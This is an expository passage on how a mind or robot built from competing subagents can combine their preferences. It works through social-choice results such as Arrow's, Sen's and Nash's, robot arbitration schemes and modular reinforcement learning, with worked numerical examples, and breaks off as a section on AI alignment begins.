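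Natural selection could set an animal's scales, because animals whose hunger too often outweighed their fear would leave fewer offspring. An engineer could adjust a robot's scales until it did its job well. Doyle and Wellman doubted that designers of reasoning systems would want to give every possible state a number, but they thought a system might learn useful numbers from experience. All these methods rely on a measure of success from outside the subagents, such as the number of offspring or how well the robot does its job. A person choosing between a career and a family may have no such measure, and adding up scores does not supply one.

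A common substitute is to rescale each subagent's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Rescaling the original scores gives totals of 1 for the tree, about 1.16 for the bush and 1 for the thicket, so the bush wins. But adding an option that neither drive would ever choose can change where the animal goes. If there is also a poisoned pool, which hunger scores at −20 and safety at 0, hunger's other rescaled scores move closer together. The totals become 1 for the tree, 1.42 for the bush and 1.67 for the thicket, so the thicket wins.

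This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as must any rule that uses more than the order of subagents' utilities when those utilities have no common scale. Greaves and Lederman (2016) show this in *Aggregating extended preferences*, using a result of Sen's.

Grades require less comparability between subagents than utilities do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that ranks each option by its middle grade and satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In the next table, the three drives keep their original rankings, which produced a circle under majority voting.

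| Drive | Tree | Bush | Thicket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | excellent | good | poor |
| Safety | poor | excellent | fair |
| Curiosity | fair | poor | excellent |
| Middle grade | fair | good | fair |

The bush now wins, and adding a poisoned pool would not change that. But "good" must mean the same thing for every drive. If each drive might have its own standard, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Middle grades also ignore extremes, so the animal would go to a place that hunger and curiosity both graded excellent even if safety graded it fatal.

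### Giving up independence

Points systems use only rankings, but they let other options affect how the whole agent ranks a pair. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, explains that the best-known points system, the Borda count, satisfies Arrow's other conditions and a weaker form of independence. This weaker form takes into account how many options each voter ranks between the two, which is a rough guide to how strongly the voter prefers one.

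The result also depends on how a mind divides up its options. Hunger and curiosity originally preferred the tree to the bush, and safety preferred the bush. With two points for first place and one for second, the tree wins by five to four. Suppose the animal instead treats the left, middle and right of the bush as three separate places, and every drive ranks them in that order. With points from four down to one, the left side of the bush beats the tree by ten to nine. The process that lists the options can therefore decide the outcome.

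Dropping independence also lets a subagent gain by lying about its preferences. Suppose hunger ranks the places tree, bush, thicket, hillside, while safety and curiosity both rank them bush, tree, thicket, hillside. If a first place earns four points and a last place earns one, the bush gets 11 points and the tree 10. If hunger falsely ranks the bush last, the bush drops to 9 and the tree wins. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if three or more options can win, any rule that picks a single winner from every combination of rankings either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a false report.

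Whether a subagent can make a false report depends on how its signal arises. A hunger signal that follows blood sugar can't misrepresent anything, because nothing adjusts it to get a particular result. But a hunger subagent that learns could come to rate the bush too low whenever the bush was the tree's main rival, if getting the outcome it favors reinforces the signal it sent. This wouldn't require any intention to deceive, though a subagent that could predict the others' votes could do it deliberately. In the model brain of Alonso and colleagues, the systems have private information about their needs, so the coordinator can't directly check what they report.

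A designer can reduce the problem by training each signal to match the need it represents and not rewarding it for winning. When subagents have fixed signals, giving up independence may do very little harm. Greaves and Lederman also recommend giving up independence when comparing different people's well-being by combining everyone's preferences about whose life they would rather lead. They know of no positive argument for independence in that setting, where manipulation has no clear meaning.

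### Preferences along one line

Some decisions give subagents no reason to exaggerate. Suppose the animal only has to choose how far to go from its burrow. Safety wants to stay home, curiosity wants to go 50 metres and hunger wants to go 100. Each drive likes a distance less the further it is from that drive's ideal, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting always produces a preference order. The middle voter's ideal ranks first, so the animal goes 50 metres. If the hunger subagent falsely reported an ideal of 1,000 metres, the middle ideal would still be 50, but the average of the three ideals would rise from 50 to 350.

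With an even number of voters, ties can prevent majority voting from producing an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a remedy in which a phantom voter with an unchanging ranking is added. In an animal with two drives, a fixed habit could act as the phantom voter. The habitual distance would win whenever it lay between the two drives' ideal distances.

The tree, the bush and the thicket cannot be arranged on such a line. A voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last. In the original rankings, hunger puts the thicket last, safety puts the tree last and curiosity puts the bush last, so none of the three can be in the middle.

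Doyle and Wellman doubted that restrictions of this kind would help with criteria for reasoning, and the same doubt applies to rival drives. Single-peaked preferences are natural when everyone cares about the same quantity but wants different amounts of it, whereas hunger and safety involve different quantities. Some evidence suggests that discussion can bring people's rankings closer to a single line, but Minsky's agencies have no common language for discussion. This restriction best suits choices of distance, speed or time, so a mind still needs another method for choosing where to go.

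### Leaving a conflict open

Doyle and Wellman's hungry donkey can leave the hay and the apples unranked, but it still has to do something, and choosing neither is the worst option by any standard it has.

A similar problem arises with beliefs. If one criterion favours having an opinion on a question and another favours having none, suspending judgement doesn't avoid the conflict, because it follows the second criterion and overrides the first. Suspending judgement is still sometimes right, as in Doyle and Wellman's example of a parent who finds two children fighting, each of whom says the other started it.

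Choosing at random would keep the donkey alive. A single random choice is harmless, but repeated ones can leave an animal worse off. Suppose an animal has no ranking between a tree and a bush, or between the bush and a slightly poorer tree. It might swap the first tree for the bush and then the bush for the poorer tree. Its preferences permit both swaps, even though every drive ranks the poorer tree below the first. The animal can prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

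Open conflicts may also be very common. Greaves and Lederman's Spinelessness Theorem applies to any rule that follows unanimous strict preferences, satisfies independence, produces transitive strict preferences and treats all members alike, provided the members' rankings can vary widely. Under such a rule, every member has a veto, so any disagreement ends in a tie or in no ranking. If each subagent were equally likely to prefer either of two options, three subagents would agree on a quarter of all pairs, and ten would agree on only one pair in 512.

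Doyle and Wellman, citing Sen, argue that it helps very little to have a mind pick only a best option without ranking the rest. A rule that picks the best from any set of options also implies a ranking, based on which options it picks over others, and the impossibility proofs generally apply to that ranking too.

### Recording that there is a conflict

An agent can also include the conflict between its subagents in its answer. In *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, Pedrito Maynard-Zhang and Daniel Lehmann distinguish a group that is indifferent between two films from one that is divided over them. An ordinary ranking would show a tie in both cases. But if a passer-by recommends one of the films, the indifferent group may as well watch it, while the divided group should hesitate because one more opinion does not resolve its disagreement.

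Their method combines the opinions of several sources, which may differ in reliability:

1. More reliable sources override less reliable ones, which count only where the more reliable ones have no view.
2. If equally reliable sources disagree about two options, the method records both opinions.
3. It then adds every comparison that follows from the recorded ones by transitivity.

The result is a ranked series of groups. Within each group, the options are either all tied or all in conflict. If the foraging animal treats its three drives equally and they all rank the hillside last, then the tree, the bush and the thicket form a group in conflict, ranked above the hillside. The animal knows that it should avoid the hillside and that its drives conflict over the other three options.

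Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann prove that their method satisfies substantially modified versions of Arrow's conditions. Other options may affect the result for a pair if they bring that pair into a conflict, and the ban on dictators applies only among sources of equal reliability.

Unanimity also becomes weaker. Suppose hunger ranks the tree first, then the thicket, then the bush, while safety ranks the bush first, then the tree, then the thicket. Both prefer the tree to the thicket. But hunger ranks the thicket above the bush and safety ranks the bush above the tree, so the third step also puts the thicket above the tree, and the animal records a conflict between the two even though its drives agree about them.

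One of Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann's examples shows how much the result of combining beliefs can depend on some sources being more reliable than others. A space robot has lost contact with a feedback system on Earth and needs to know whether to keep sending data. An agent on Earth consults a technician, a manager and a programmer. If the agent trusts them in that order, the robot correctly learns that the feedback system has crashed and that it should keep sending, but if the agent trusts them equally, every belief is in conflict.

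The record is useful to a mind because it shows where more thought or information might help. The mind can also use it to avoid letting a small bonus settle a serious dispute. But an animal that has to move still needs some way to choose within the group.

### Giving each subagent its own area

Many conflicts would disappear if hunger decided what to eat and safety decided where to sleep. The main obstacle is a paradox Sen published in 1970, which shows that dividing decisions this way can make the animal's preferences circular. Suppose hunger decides between A and B, and safety decides between C and D. Hunger ranks the four options D, A, B, C, and safety ranks them B, C, D, A. The animal then prefers A to B because hunger does, B to C because both drives do, C to D because safety does, and D to A because both drives do.

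This happens because each drive has preferences about the other's area. Stanford's *Aggregation* calls such preferences nosy and illustrates them with Sen's story of a controversial book. A prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let a lewd neighbour do so. The neighbour most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each controls their own reading, the prude refuses the book and the neighbour reads it, though both would have preferred the prude to read it.

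Both of the animal's drives are nosy. Hunger ranks D over C, although safety decides that pair in favor of C, and safety ranks B over A, although hunger decides that pair in favor of A. If either drive were indifferent between the two options the other decides, the circle could not form.

A designer can therefore avoid the paradox by building subagents that care only about their own areas. This is easier in some cases than others. A system that regulates body temperature may be indifferent to the flavour of a meal, but hunger will have preferences about sleeping places, because where an animal sleeps affects how far it has to walk for food. The alternative is to respect each drive's authority and give up unanimity. The animal might then settle on A, although both drives prefer D, or on C, although both prefer B.

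Dividing a decision into separate yes-or-no questions can have the same result. Suppose hunger wants to gather food, safety wants to repair the burrow and curiosity wants to explore. Each drive gains 3 from its own project and loses 1 from each of the others, which use up energy. If the drives vote on each project separately, they reject all three by two to one and gain nothing, even though each drive would gain 1 if the animal did all three.

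### Bargains and lotteries

The drives could get that gain by trading votes. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a similar arrangement, the moral parliament, for a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates negotiate before they vote, so those whose theory puts great weight on one issue can give way on others in exchange for support. To keep a majority from ignoring everyone else, Bostrom suggested in 2009 that delegates should negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote.

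The delegates are imaginary, and the person works out what they would agree to. Real subagents would have to understand one another's offers and keep their promises, and Minsky thought that small agents know too little for this. Even capable subagents may have trouble keeping promises. If safety agrees to visit the tree today in return for a quiet day tomorrow, hunger may have no reason to keep its side of the deal once it has eaten.

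A mind could avoid negotiation by calculating a fair bargain directly. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the parties' gains from each outcome and choosing the outcome with the largest product. A party's gain is how much better it does than it would without an agreement. Suppose that without agreement the animal ends up on the hillside, which is worth 0 to both drives. Using the scores from the first table, the product is 0 for the tree, 30 for the bush and 0 for the thicket, so the animal goes to the bush. Doubling hunger's scores doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, so Nash's formula does not need a common scale.

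However, Nash's formula depends heavily on what happens if the subagents don't agree. Suppose the animal would instead eat some stored food, which is worth 5 to hunger and 0 to safety. The bush now gives hunger a gain of only 1, so the bush's product falls to 5. A gamble with a 3/8 chance of the tree and a 5/8 chance of the bush has a product of about 7.8, the highest possible. Hunger does better only because it would lose less if there were no agreement. Nash's formula therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, since an outcome that nobody chooses affects the ranking of the others. It would also favour a subagent like Minsky's Eat, which takes control when others fail to agree.

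A simpler method is to pick a drive at random and do what it wants. No drive can gain by lying, because its report matters only when it is picked. But with the scores above, an even chance of following hunger or safety is worth 5 to hunger and 4.5 to safety, so both would prefer the compromise of going to the bush, which is worth 6 and 5. The animal would also have to stick with the result for a whole trip, since a new draw every few steps could leave it walking back and forth.

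### Whether a single mind needs a general rule

A more basic objection is that these workarounds are unnecessary. A particular mind has one set of subagents with one set of preferences, so it needs only a good answer for those preferences, not a rule for every combination of rankings.

Ian Little made a similar objection to Arrow in 1952. He said that if people's tastes changed, society might need a new ranking, but there was no reason for it to correspond to the old one in any particular way. His objection targets conditions such as independence, which compare a rule's results for different sets of preferences.

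One reply is Doyle and Wellman's case for modular design, since a system that gains new criteria needs a rule that can handle them. Animals and people need such a rule too, because their preferences keep changing and a rule that suited only their current ones would soon be of little use.

One could reply that a mind might use a different rule for each situation. Greaves and Lederman reject this move for their own problem because the separate rules together amount to one large rule that assigns an answer to every situation, and any good reasons for Arrow's conditions apply to that rule too. Their argument is good, but it depends on the reasons for the conditions, and the reasons for independence are weak, especially for subagents that can't misreport.

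Other theorems avoid the issue by considering only one set of preferences. Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved such versions of Arrow's theorem in 1976. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives two simple ones, the first for two people and the second for two or more. Both require the preferences to be diverse. The first also requires neutrality, which means that if the subagents divide over two pairs of options in the same way, the whole must rank both pairs in the same way.

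The original rankings of hunger and safety are enough to show how such a theorem works. Hunger ranks the tree first, then the bush, then the thicket, and safety ranks the bush first, then the thicket, then the tree.

1. Both drives prefer the bush to the thicket, so the animal does too.
2. Hunger prefers the tree to the bush and the tree to the thicket, and safety disagrees both times. By neutrality, the animal must treat these two conflicts alike.
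3. If it ranked both pairs as tied, the bush and the thicket would each tie with the tree, and so with each other. This contradicts step 1.
4. One drive must therefore win both conflicts, and the animal's ranking is identical to that drive's.

No other set of rankings is involved, so it does not help that the mind has only one. But neutrality is a demanding condition, because it forbids sensible compromises such as this one. Suppose hunger scores the tree, the bush and the thicket at 10, 6 and 0, and safety scores them at 0, 9 and 5 on the same scale. The totals are 10, 15 and 5, so safety wins the conflict between the tree and the bush. Hunger wins the one between the tree and the thicket, because it cares much more about that choice than about the first.

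The word "dictator" also means less when there is only one set of preferences. Aanund Hylland pointed out that someone whose ranking matches the group's on a single occasion may just have been on the winning side of every issue. To show that hunger has power over the animal, we would need to know what the animal would do if the drives had different preferences. The objection therefore succeeds for a mind whose preferences never change, but few minds are like that. For the others, the reply from modular design is stronger than the theorems about a single set of preferences.

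### Doyle and Wellman's verdict on minds

At the end of their article, Doyle and Wellman asked whether their results explain why people have inconsistent beliefs and preferences. A mind's agencies can take the place of the criteria in the theorem, which suggests that the results do explain this, but Doyle and Wellman thought that the theorem's conditions apply to minds with different force.

They found dictatorship even less acceptable in a mental society than in a set of default rules, because the point of society-of-mind theories is that no central part is in charge. Even a dictator with limited power seemed to them more like a feature of a bureaucracy.

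They found it harder to justify excluding numerical preferences. Several designs for reasoning systems, including neural networks, already use numbers to represent degrees of belief or other states. Without a theory of where preferences come from, it is hard to insist that a mental agent can only rank its options. This weakens the case for impossibility, but only if the agents' numbers share a common scale.

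Doyle and Wellman also thought that a mind might not need a rule for every combination of preferences, and could work well enough even if it could not take in or obey some of them. How well it worked would depend on how often troublesome conflicts arose and how much harm they did, so Doyle and Wellman proposed comparing methods by estimating both. The economist Gordon Tullock had argued in 1967 that majority voting gives nearly rational results when there are many voters, but Doyle and Wellman were not sure that his assumptions held for reasoning. An animal with only three drives would also have far fewer voters than his argument assumes.

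For these reasons they drew no general conclusion about whether a society of independent agents can be rational as a whole. They expected group choice theory to be more useful for studying particular designs, but few theories of mental societies were then concrete enough to analyze this way.

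## Robots and learning systems built from competing modules since 1986

A robot with several goals has to choose an action at every moment, so robot builders could not wait for a general theory of mental societies. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), published the same year as Minsky's book, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a robot controlled by many simple modules. Brooks settled conflicts between modules by fixed priority, and later builders tried votes, bids and learned scores. Each method does only part of what an aggregation rule does, since it picks one action but need not rank the others.

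### Fixed priority

Brooks wanted a robot that could pursue several goals, use several sensors, keep working when something went wrong and gain new abilities over time. He arranged the robot's abilities in eight levels. At the lowest level, the robot avoids contact with objects. At the second it wanders, and at the third it explores. Higher levels include building a map, noticing changes and making plans to change the world. The builder adds a layer of control for each level. The layers consist of modules that run independently and exchange very little information, much like Minsky's agencies, which have no common language.

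A higher layer can take over from a lower one by suppressing its outputs. The lower layer keeps running, so it can act again as soon as the suppression ends. This is lexicographic priority, because each layer's outputs take effect only where no higher layer suppresses them. The method needs no scores, and it worked well enough for a robot to wander around a laboratory that nobody had specially arranged for it.

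Brooks's levels make a new layer easy to rank because it goes on top. But this order suits abilities that build on one another better than it suits rival goals. A delivery robot should recharge when its battery is low and deliver parcels when the battery is nearly full, so neither goal should always come first. Even when abilities do build on one another, the builder has to limit what a higher layer can suppress, because an exploring layer that could suppress all collision avoidance might drive the robot into a wall.

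### Votes

Fixed priority also leaves out how strongly each module favors an action. An obstacle-avoiding module may rate left only slightly above right, while a road-following module rates right far above left. Rosenblatt (1997) describes a design that can use this information, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN). Each module votes for or against every possible action, and an arbitrator picks the action that best satisfies the votes, taking the modules' priorities into account.

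Suppose a vehicle is approaching a rock, and two modules give each direction a vote between −1 and 1.

| Direction | Avoid obstacles | Follow the road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Straight on | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Right | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |

If the arbitrator adds the votes, the vehicle goes right, which is safe and keeps it on the road. If obstacle avoidance had fixed priority, the vehicle would go left and leave the road. Averaging the two modules' top-rated directions would be worst, because the average of left and right is straight ahead, into the rock. Rosenblatt's arbitrator avoids this by choosing one of the candidate actions instead of averaging commands.

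Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* mentions that the project tried various voting schemes. Multiplying each module's votes by a weight and adding them up gives the weighted sum that Harsanyi's theorem supports. In an earlier paper, Rosenblatt (1995) reported that the architecture had controlled Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles, outdoor test vehicles at Martin Marietta, and indoor robots at Hughes Research Labs. It handled road following, cross-country driving and remote control while avoiding obstacles.

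### Learning the scores

Modules can also learn how strongly to prefer each action. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. Many such programs learn a score, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. The score estimates the immediate reward plus later rewards, which count for less the further away they are. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 when one step away and 8.1 when two steps away. A single learner normally takes the action with the highest score.

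In modular reinforcement learning, each module has its own reward and learns its own scores for the possible actions. All the modules observe what the agent does, and an arbitrator uses their scores to choose the next action.

Dividing a task among modules has the advantage that each module has less to learn. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to deal with every combination of positions for the rabbit, the food and the wolf, which makes 15,625 situations. If one module handles the food and another the wolf, each has to deal with only 625. The rabbit has four possible moves, and each move needs a score in each situation, so the single learner needs 62,500 scores and the two modules need 5,000 in total.

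### Bids based on expected losses

A learner acting alone uses its action scores only to find the best action. Humphrys points out in *Action Selection in a hypothetical house robot* that in an agent made of competing modules, the scores also show how much a module would lose if the agent took a different action, and therefore where the module can compromise. Humphrys (1997) based a method called W-learning on this idea in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*. Each module learns a bid, W, from what it loses when another module is in control, and the module with the highest bid chooses the action.

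The foraging animal's earlier scores can illustrate this. Hunger scored the tree at 10, the bush at 6 and the thicket at 0, and safety scored them at 0, 5 and 9.

1. Hunger's favourite is the tree, and safety's is the thicket.
2. When safety is in control, hunger gets 0 instead of 10, so its bid moves towards 10.
3. When hunger is in control, safety gets 0 instead of 9, so its bid moves towards 9.
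4. Hunger ends up with the higher bid, and the animal goes to the tree.

Humphrys describes W-learning as a strategy to "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness", but it minimizes the worst loss only among the actions that some module ranks first. In the example, it chooses the tree because safety would lose 9 there, while hunger would lose 10 at the thicket. Each drive would lose only 4 at the bush, but the bush is not a candidate because neither drive ranks it first. Adding up the drives' scores would have selected this compromise.

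Minsky didn't specify how to measure an agency's strength. W-learning measures it by how much a module would lose in the current situation if another module chose the action. When no predator is near, the safety module would lose little, so its bid falls and the hunger module can take control. The modules don't have to cooperate or have any information about one another.

There is no penalty for winning, so a module that could choose its own bid would benefit from exaggerating it. W-learning prevents this by calculating bids from the losses that modules actually experience. The modules' scores must still be on a common scale, because multiplying all of the safety module's scores by 1.2 would raise its bid to 10.8 and send the animal to the thicket.

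Other methods of this kind have the same limitation. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) describes one by Zhang, Song and Ballard that follows the module whose scores vary most between actions. A module that scores every action about equally then has little influence, but multiplying its scores by ten would make them vary ten times as much.

In a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, Humphrys (1996) compared eight methods of choosing among learning modules, some of them centralised and cooperative. According to Simpkins and Isbell, on problems like the rabbit's, a negotiated version of W-learning did worse than adding up scores. One reason may be that W-learning cannot choose compromises.

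### Why added scores can overrate an action

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition in 2003. Each module reports its score for every action, and the arbitrator chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

This is an unweighted sum, which makes sense if the whole agent's reward is the sum of the modules' rewards. But the total is correct only if the modules make the same assumption about what the agent will do later. Under a common learning method called Q-learning, their assumptions differ, because each module scores an action as if it alone will make every later choice.

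Suppose an animal is standing between food on its left and water on its right. Reaching the food gives the hunger module a reward of 10, and reaching the water gives the thirst module a reward of 10. Reaching either ends the trip. The animal can also wait a step for no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. After Q-learning, the modules give the actions these scores:

| Action | Hunger | Thirst | Total |
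|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The hunger module's score for waiting is 9, based on the assumption that the animal will go left on the next step, and the thirst module's score is also 9, based on the assumption that it will go right. The animal can't do both, so it can't achieve the total of 18. But waiting has the highest total, so the animal waits. The same thing happens at every later step, so the animal never eats or drinks.

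A different learning method, Sarsa, can repair this. The two methods differ in one term:

- **Q-learning** moves the score for an action towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum covers every action available there.
- **Sarsa** moves it towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose both modules switch to Sarsa, starting from the scores in the table, and each update completely replaces the old score. The animal waits twice in a row, so each module's score for waiting drops from 9 to 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. The next wait lowers it to 7.29. After six updates it is about 4.8, and the total for waiting, 9.6, is lower than the total for moving. If the animal then goes left, hunger's score for waiting becomes 9 and thirst's becomes 0. Their total is 9, the correct value of reaching the food one step late.

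Russell and Zimdars showed that the modules' scores lead to the best behaviour for the whole agent if every module uses Sarsa, but can lead to worse behaviour if the modules use Q-learning. Simpkins and Isbell add that the Sarsa result requires the modules' rewards to be on comparable scales.

It also matters which version of Sarsa the modules use. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) studies learners whose chosen actions can be changed from outside, as a module's are by the other modules in a divided agent. Earlier experiments had found that Sarsa takes such changes into account and Q-learning ignores them, but the paper shows that one way of extending Sarsa to this setting eventually matches Q-learning. In the example, Sarsa works because both modules learn from the animal's real next action. If the hunger module learned from the action it would have chosen itself,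 its score for waiting would go back to 9.

### An impossibility argument for learning modules

Q-decomposition assumes that the modules' rewards are already on the same scale. Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas questioned this in their 2006 paper "On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming". In partial programming, people write part of an agent's behaviour and leave the rest to learning. Bhat and his colleagues argued that such an agent's modules will often have different goals, and that methods designed for a shared goal may then fail. In Simpkins and Isbell's account of the argument, an ideal arbitrator would handle any set of modules and satisfy unanimity, independence and the ban on dictators. It would also be scale invariant, meaning that multiplying all of one module's scores by the same positive number wouldn't change the agent's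 choice.

When there are at least three actions, no arbitrator meets all five conditions. Arrow left out strength of preference. Learning modules have strengths of preference, but scale invariance has the same effect as Arrow's omission because it stops the arbitrator from comparing them.

As stated, though, scale invariance is too weak to produce the impossibility. An arbitrator that multiplies the modules' scores together, as Nash's formula multiplies gains, is scale invariant, and it also meets the other conditions as long as all scores are positive.

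Multiplication fails if the zero point of a scale is also arbitrary. Suppose hunger scores the tree, the bush and the thicket at 10, 6 and 1, and safety scores them at 1, 5 and 9. The products are 10, 30 and 9, so the animal goes to the bush. Adding 20 to each of safety's scores changes the products to 210, 150 and 29, so the animal goes to the tree, although safety's preferences haven't changed. In tasks that never end, like the rabbit's, a programmer can add a fixed amount to a module's reward at every step without changing what the module prefers. An arbitrator for such modules should also ignore these shifts, and then the impossibility holds. But a designer who can give every module a meaningful zero can avoid it.

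Whether the scores are comparable depends on how people built the system. Simpkins and Isbell mention systems that added modules' scores to schedule eye movements, control robots, plan maintenance in the petroleum industry and plan interactive stories. In each case, a single team wrote all the modules and gave them comparable rewards, so the argument's main assumption, that the scores aren't comparable, was false. That assumption is much more plausible when different programmers write the modules, because each may have chosen a sensible scale without knowing what the others were using.

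Simpkins and Isbell tested the effect of mismatched reward scales on their rabbit. The food module received 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 on every other step. The wolf module lost 1 for meeting the wolf and received 0.1 on every other step. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the agent that added the modules' scores settled at a lower level of performance. This confirms that mismatched scales can do harm, though an engineer who could measure the rabbit's performance might be able to correct them.

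### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat and his colleagues proposed a "benevolent dictator", a module that decides which of the others to follow. Simpkins and Isbell turned this idea into a working method called Arbi-Q. Its arbitrator is itself a reinforcement learner whose only actions are to follow the food module or the wolf module. Its reward is 1 when the rabbit finds food, 0 when the rabbit meets the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step.

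In an example from Simpkins, a wolf stands between a rabbit and food. Following the food module earns a reward of 0.5 now and nothing on the next step, when the wolf eats the rabbit. Following the wolf module earns 0.5 now and at least another 0.5 on the next step, which is worth 0.45 after discounting. The arbitrator scores the two modules at 0.5 and 0.95, so it follows the wolf module and the rabbit runs away.

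Multiplying a module's rewards doesn't change which action it scores highest, so Arbi-Q did just as well after the wolf module's rewards increased tenfold. It also did about as well as an agent that added the modules' scores when those scores were comparable. But the test gave Arbi-Q an advantage, because its arbitrator learned from the measure the experimenters used to judge performance, while the agent that added scores never received that measure. Arbi-Q's performance may therefore be due as much to having an overall goal as to how it chooses between modules.

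"Dictator" is a slightly misleading name for this arbitrator because it isn't one of the competing modules and has no separate goal of food or safety. It avoids the impossibility by using a measure of how good each outcome is for the whole agent, which the modules don't provide. Somebody has to write the arbitrator's reward, which means deciding how much danger to accept for a meal, and Arbi-Q learns how to act on that decision.

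Like W-learning, Arbi-Q always takes some module's favourite action, so it would never send the foraging animal to the bush. It may also lose much of the reduction in what the agent has to learn, because if the arbitrator needs to know where the rabbit, the food and the wolf all are, it faces the same 15,625 situations as a single learner. It still needs only half as many scores, because it chooses between two modules instead of four moves. Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q only in a small world, where a table could hold all the scores. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, addresses the same problem of mismatched scales for modules that use neural networks.

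### Whether dividing an agent helps

Even when a designer can write a reward for the whole agent, one reason to use separate modules instead of a single learner may be that they need less memory. In the rabbit's problem, a brain with room for 10,000 scores could hold both modules but not the single learner's 62,500. Natural selection for survival might then favour rabbits with two modules, even if the modules often disagree.

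This is only an analogy for Livnat and Pippenger's mathematical argument, but it helps explain their conclusion that conflict can emerge within a collective even when natural selection acts only on the collective. Such conflict doesn't require parts that can gain at the expense of the whole, as a gene does when it spreads despite harming the body. Their result doesn't establish how much of the conflict in real brains is useful.

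Another reason is that a single reward cannot express every goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. Harsanyi's original theorem covers every possible gamble over a finite set of outcomes, while a learner may face infinitely many histories and can produce only some gambles. The new theorem implies that a single reward can replace several only if the agent ranks its ways of behaving by a weighted sum of the separate long-run rewards.

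Suppose one behavior scores 10 for hunger and 0 for thirst, another scores 0 for hunger and 10 for thirst, and a third chooses between them by coin toss. An agent that ranks behaviors by the lower of the two drives' expected scores puts the coin toss first, because each drive's expected score is then 5. A weighted sum always places the coin toss halfway between the other two, so it can never rank it above both. An agent that adds its modules' scores therefore has no advantage here over a single learner, which could pursue the same sum.

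Experiments by Dulberg and colleagues in 2022 suggest that dividing such an agent can still make learning easier. Their divided agent, which added four modules' scores, needed almost no random exploration and kept three needs steady after the experimenters froze the fourth. The comparison was fair to the single learner. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, which the divided agent split among four networks and the single learner used in one. Both agents saw the nine squares around them and the levels of all four needs, and both learned over 30,000 steps without restarting. Both also used the discount factor that suited the single learner best.

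The discount factor was 0.5, which may also have helped the divided agent. Its modules used Q-learning, so each scored moves as if it would choose the later moves too. At 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for only an eighth of its value, which limits the effect of this mistake. The divided agent might do worse on a task that requires more planning.

The test with the frozen need is weaker evidence than it appears because the two agents had different reward formulas. Let d be the distance between a need's level and its target. Each module received a reward for reducing d², while the single learner received a reward for reducing the square root of d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴. The target was 5 and the experimenters froze the fourth need at 20, so d₄ was 15.

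Now suppose the first need moves from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1, while the second and third are on target.

| Fourth need | Reward to the first module | Reward to the single learner |
|---|---|---|
| On target | 3 | 3 |
| Frozen at 20 | 3 | about 0.03 |

Freezing one need made the single learner's reward for the same improvement about ninety times smaller, so its failure to recover may come partly from the reward formula rather than from its being a single learner. A single learner rewarded for reducing d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² would not have this problem. This objection applies less to the finding about exploration, which doesn't depend on freezing a need at an extreme level.

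Dulberg and colleagues also suggest considering divided agents because the brain may not use a common currency for its needs. But their own agent adds its modules' scores, which treats those scores as a common currency. They suggest that another learner could adjust the drives' weights, which would resemble Arbi-Q's arbitrator. Their 2023 follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, proposes that the advantages of dividing an agent may explain why people have long been described as having multiple selves. The simulations make this more plausible, but they can't show that human minds are divided in the same way.

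In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), swarm robots learn how to respond to collisions, and a "council" merges the outputs of each robot's modules. The council can merge directions of movement but not two complete collision-avoidance algorithms, so the experimenters tested whether robots that learned to use simple movements would perform worse than robots that learned to choose among three existing algorithms. The robots using simple movements performed better. This comparison concerns the kind of action the robots learn, so it neither confirms nor overturns the findings of Dulberg and colleagues. A council that merges directions also has to avoid the error in the rock example, where the average of left and right was straight ahead.

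## Subagents in AI alignment theory since 2017

Researchers in AI alignment study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Unlike robot builders, who can adjust a set of modules until the robot does its job, they often have to reason about systems that nobody has built yet. Many have relied on the argument that they can ignore a highly capable system's inner parts, because the system as a whole will act as if it had one utility function. In much of the field's work on subagents, researchers either dispute that argument or study how a group of subagents would come to act as one.

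### The coherence argument

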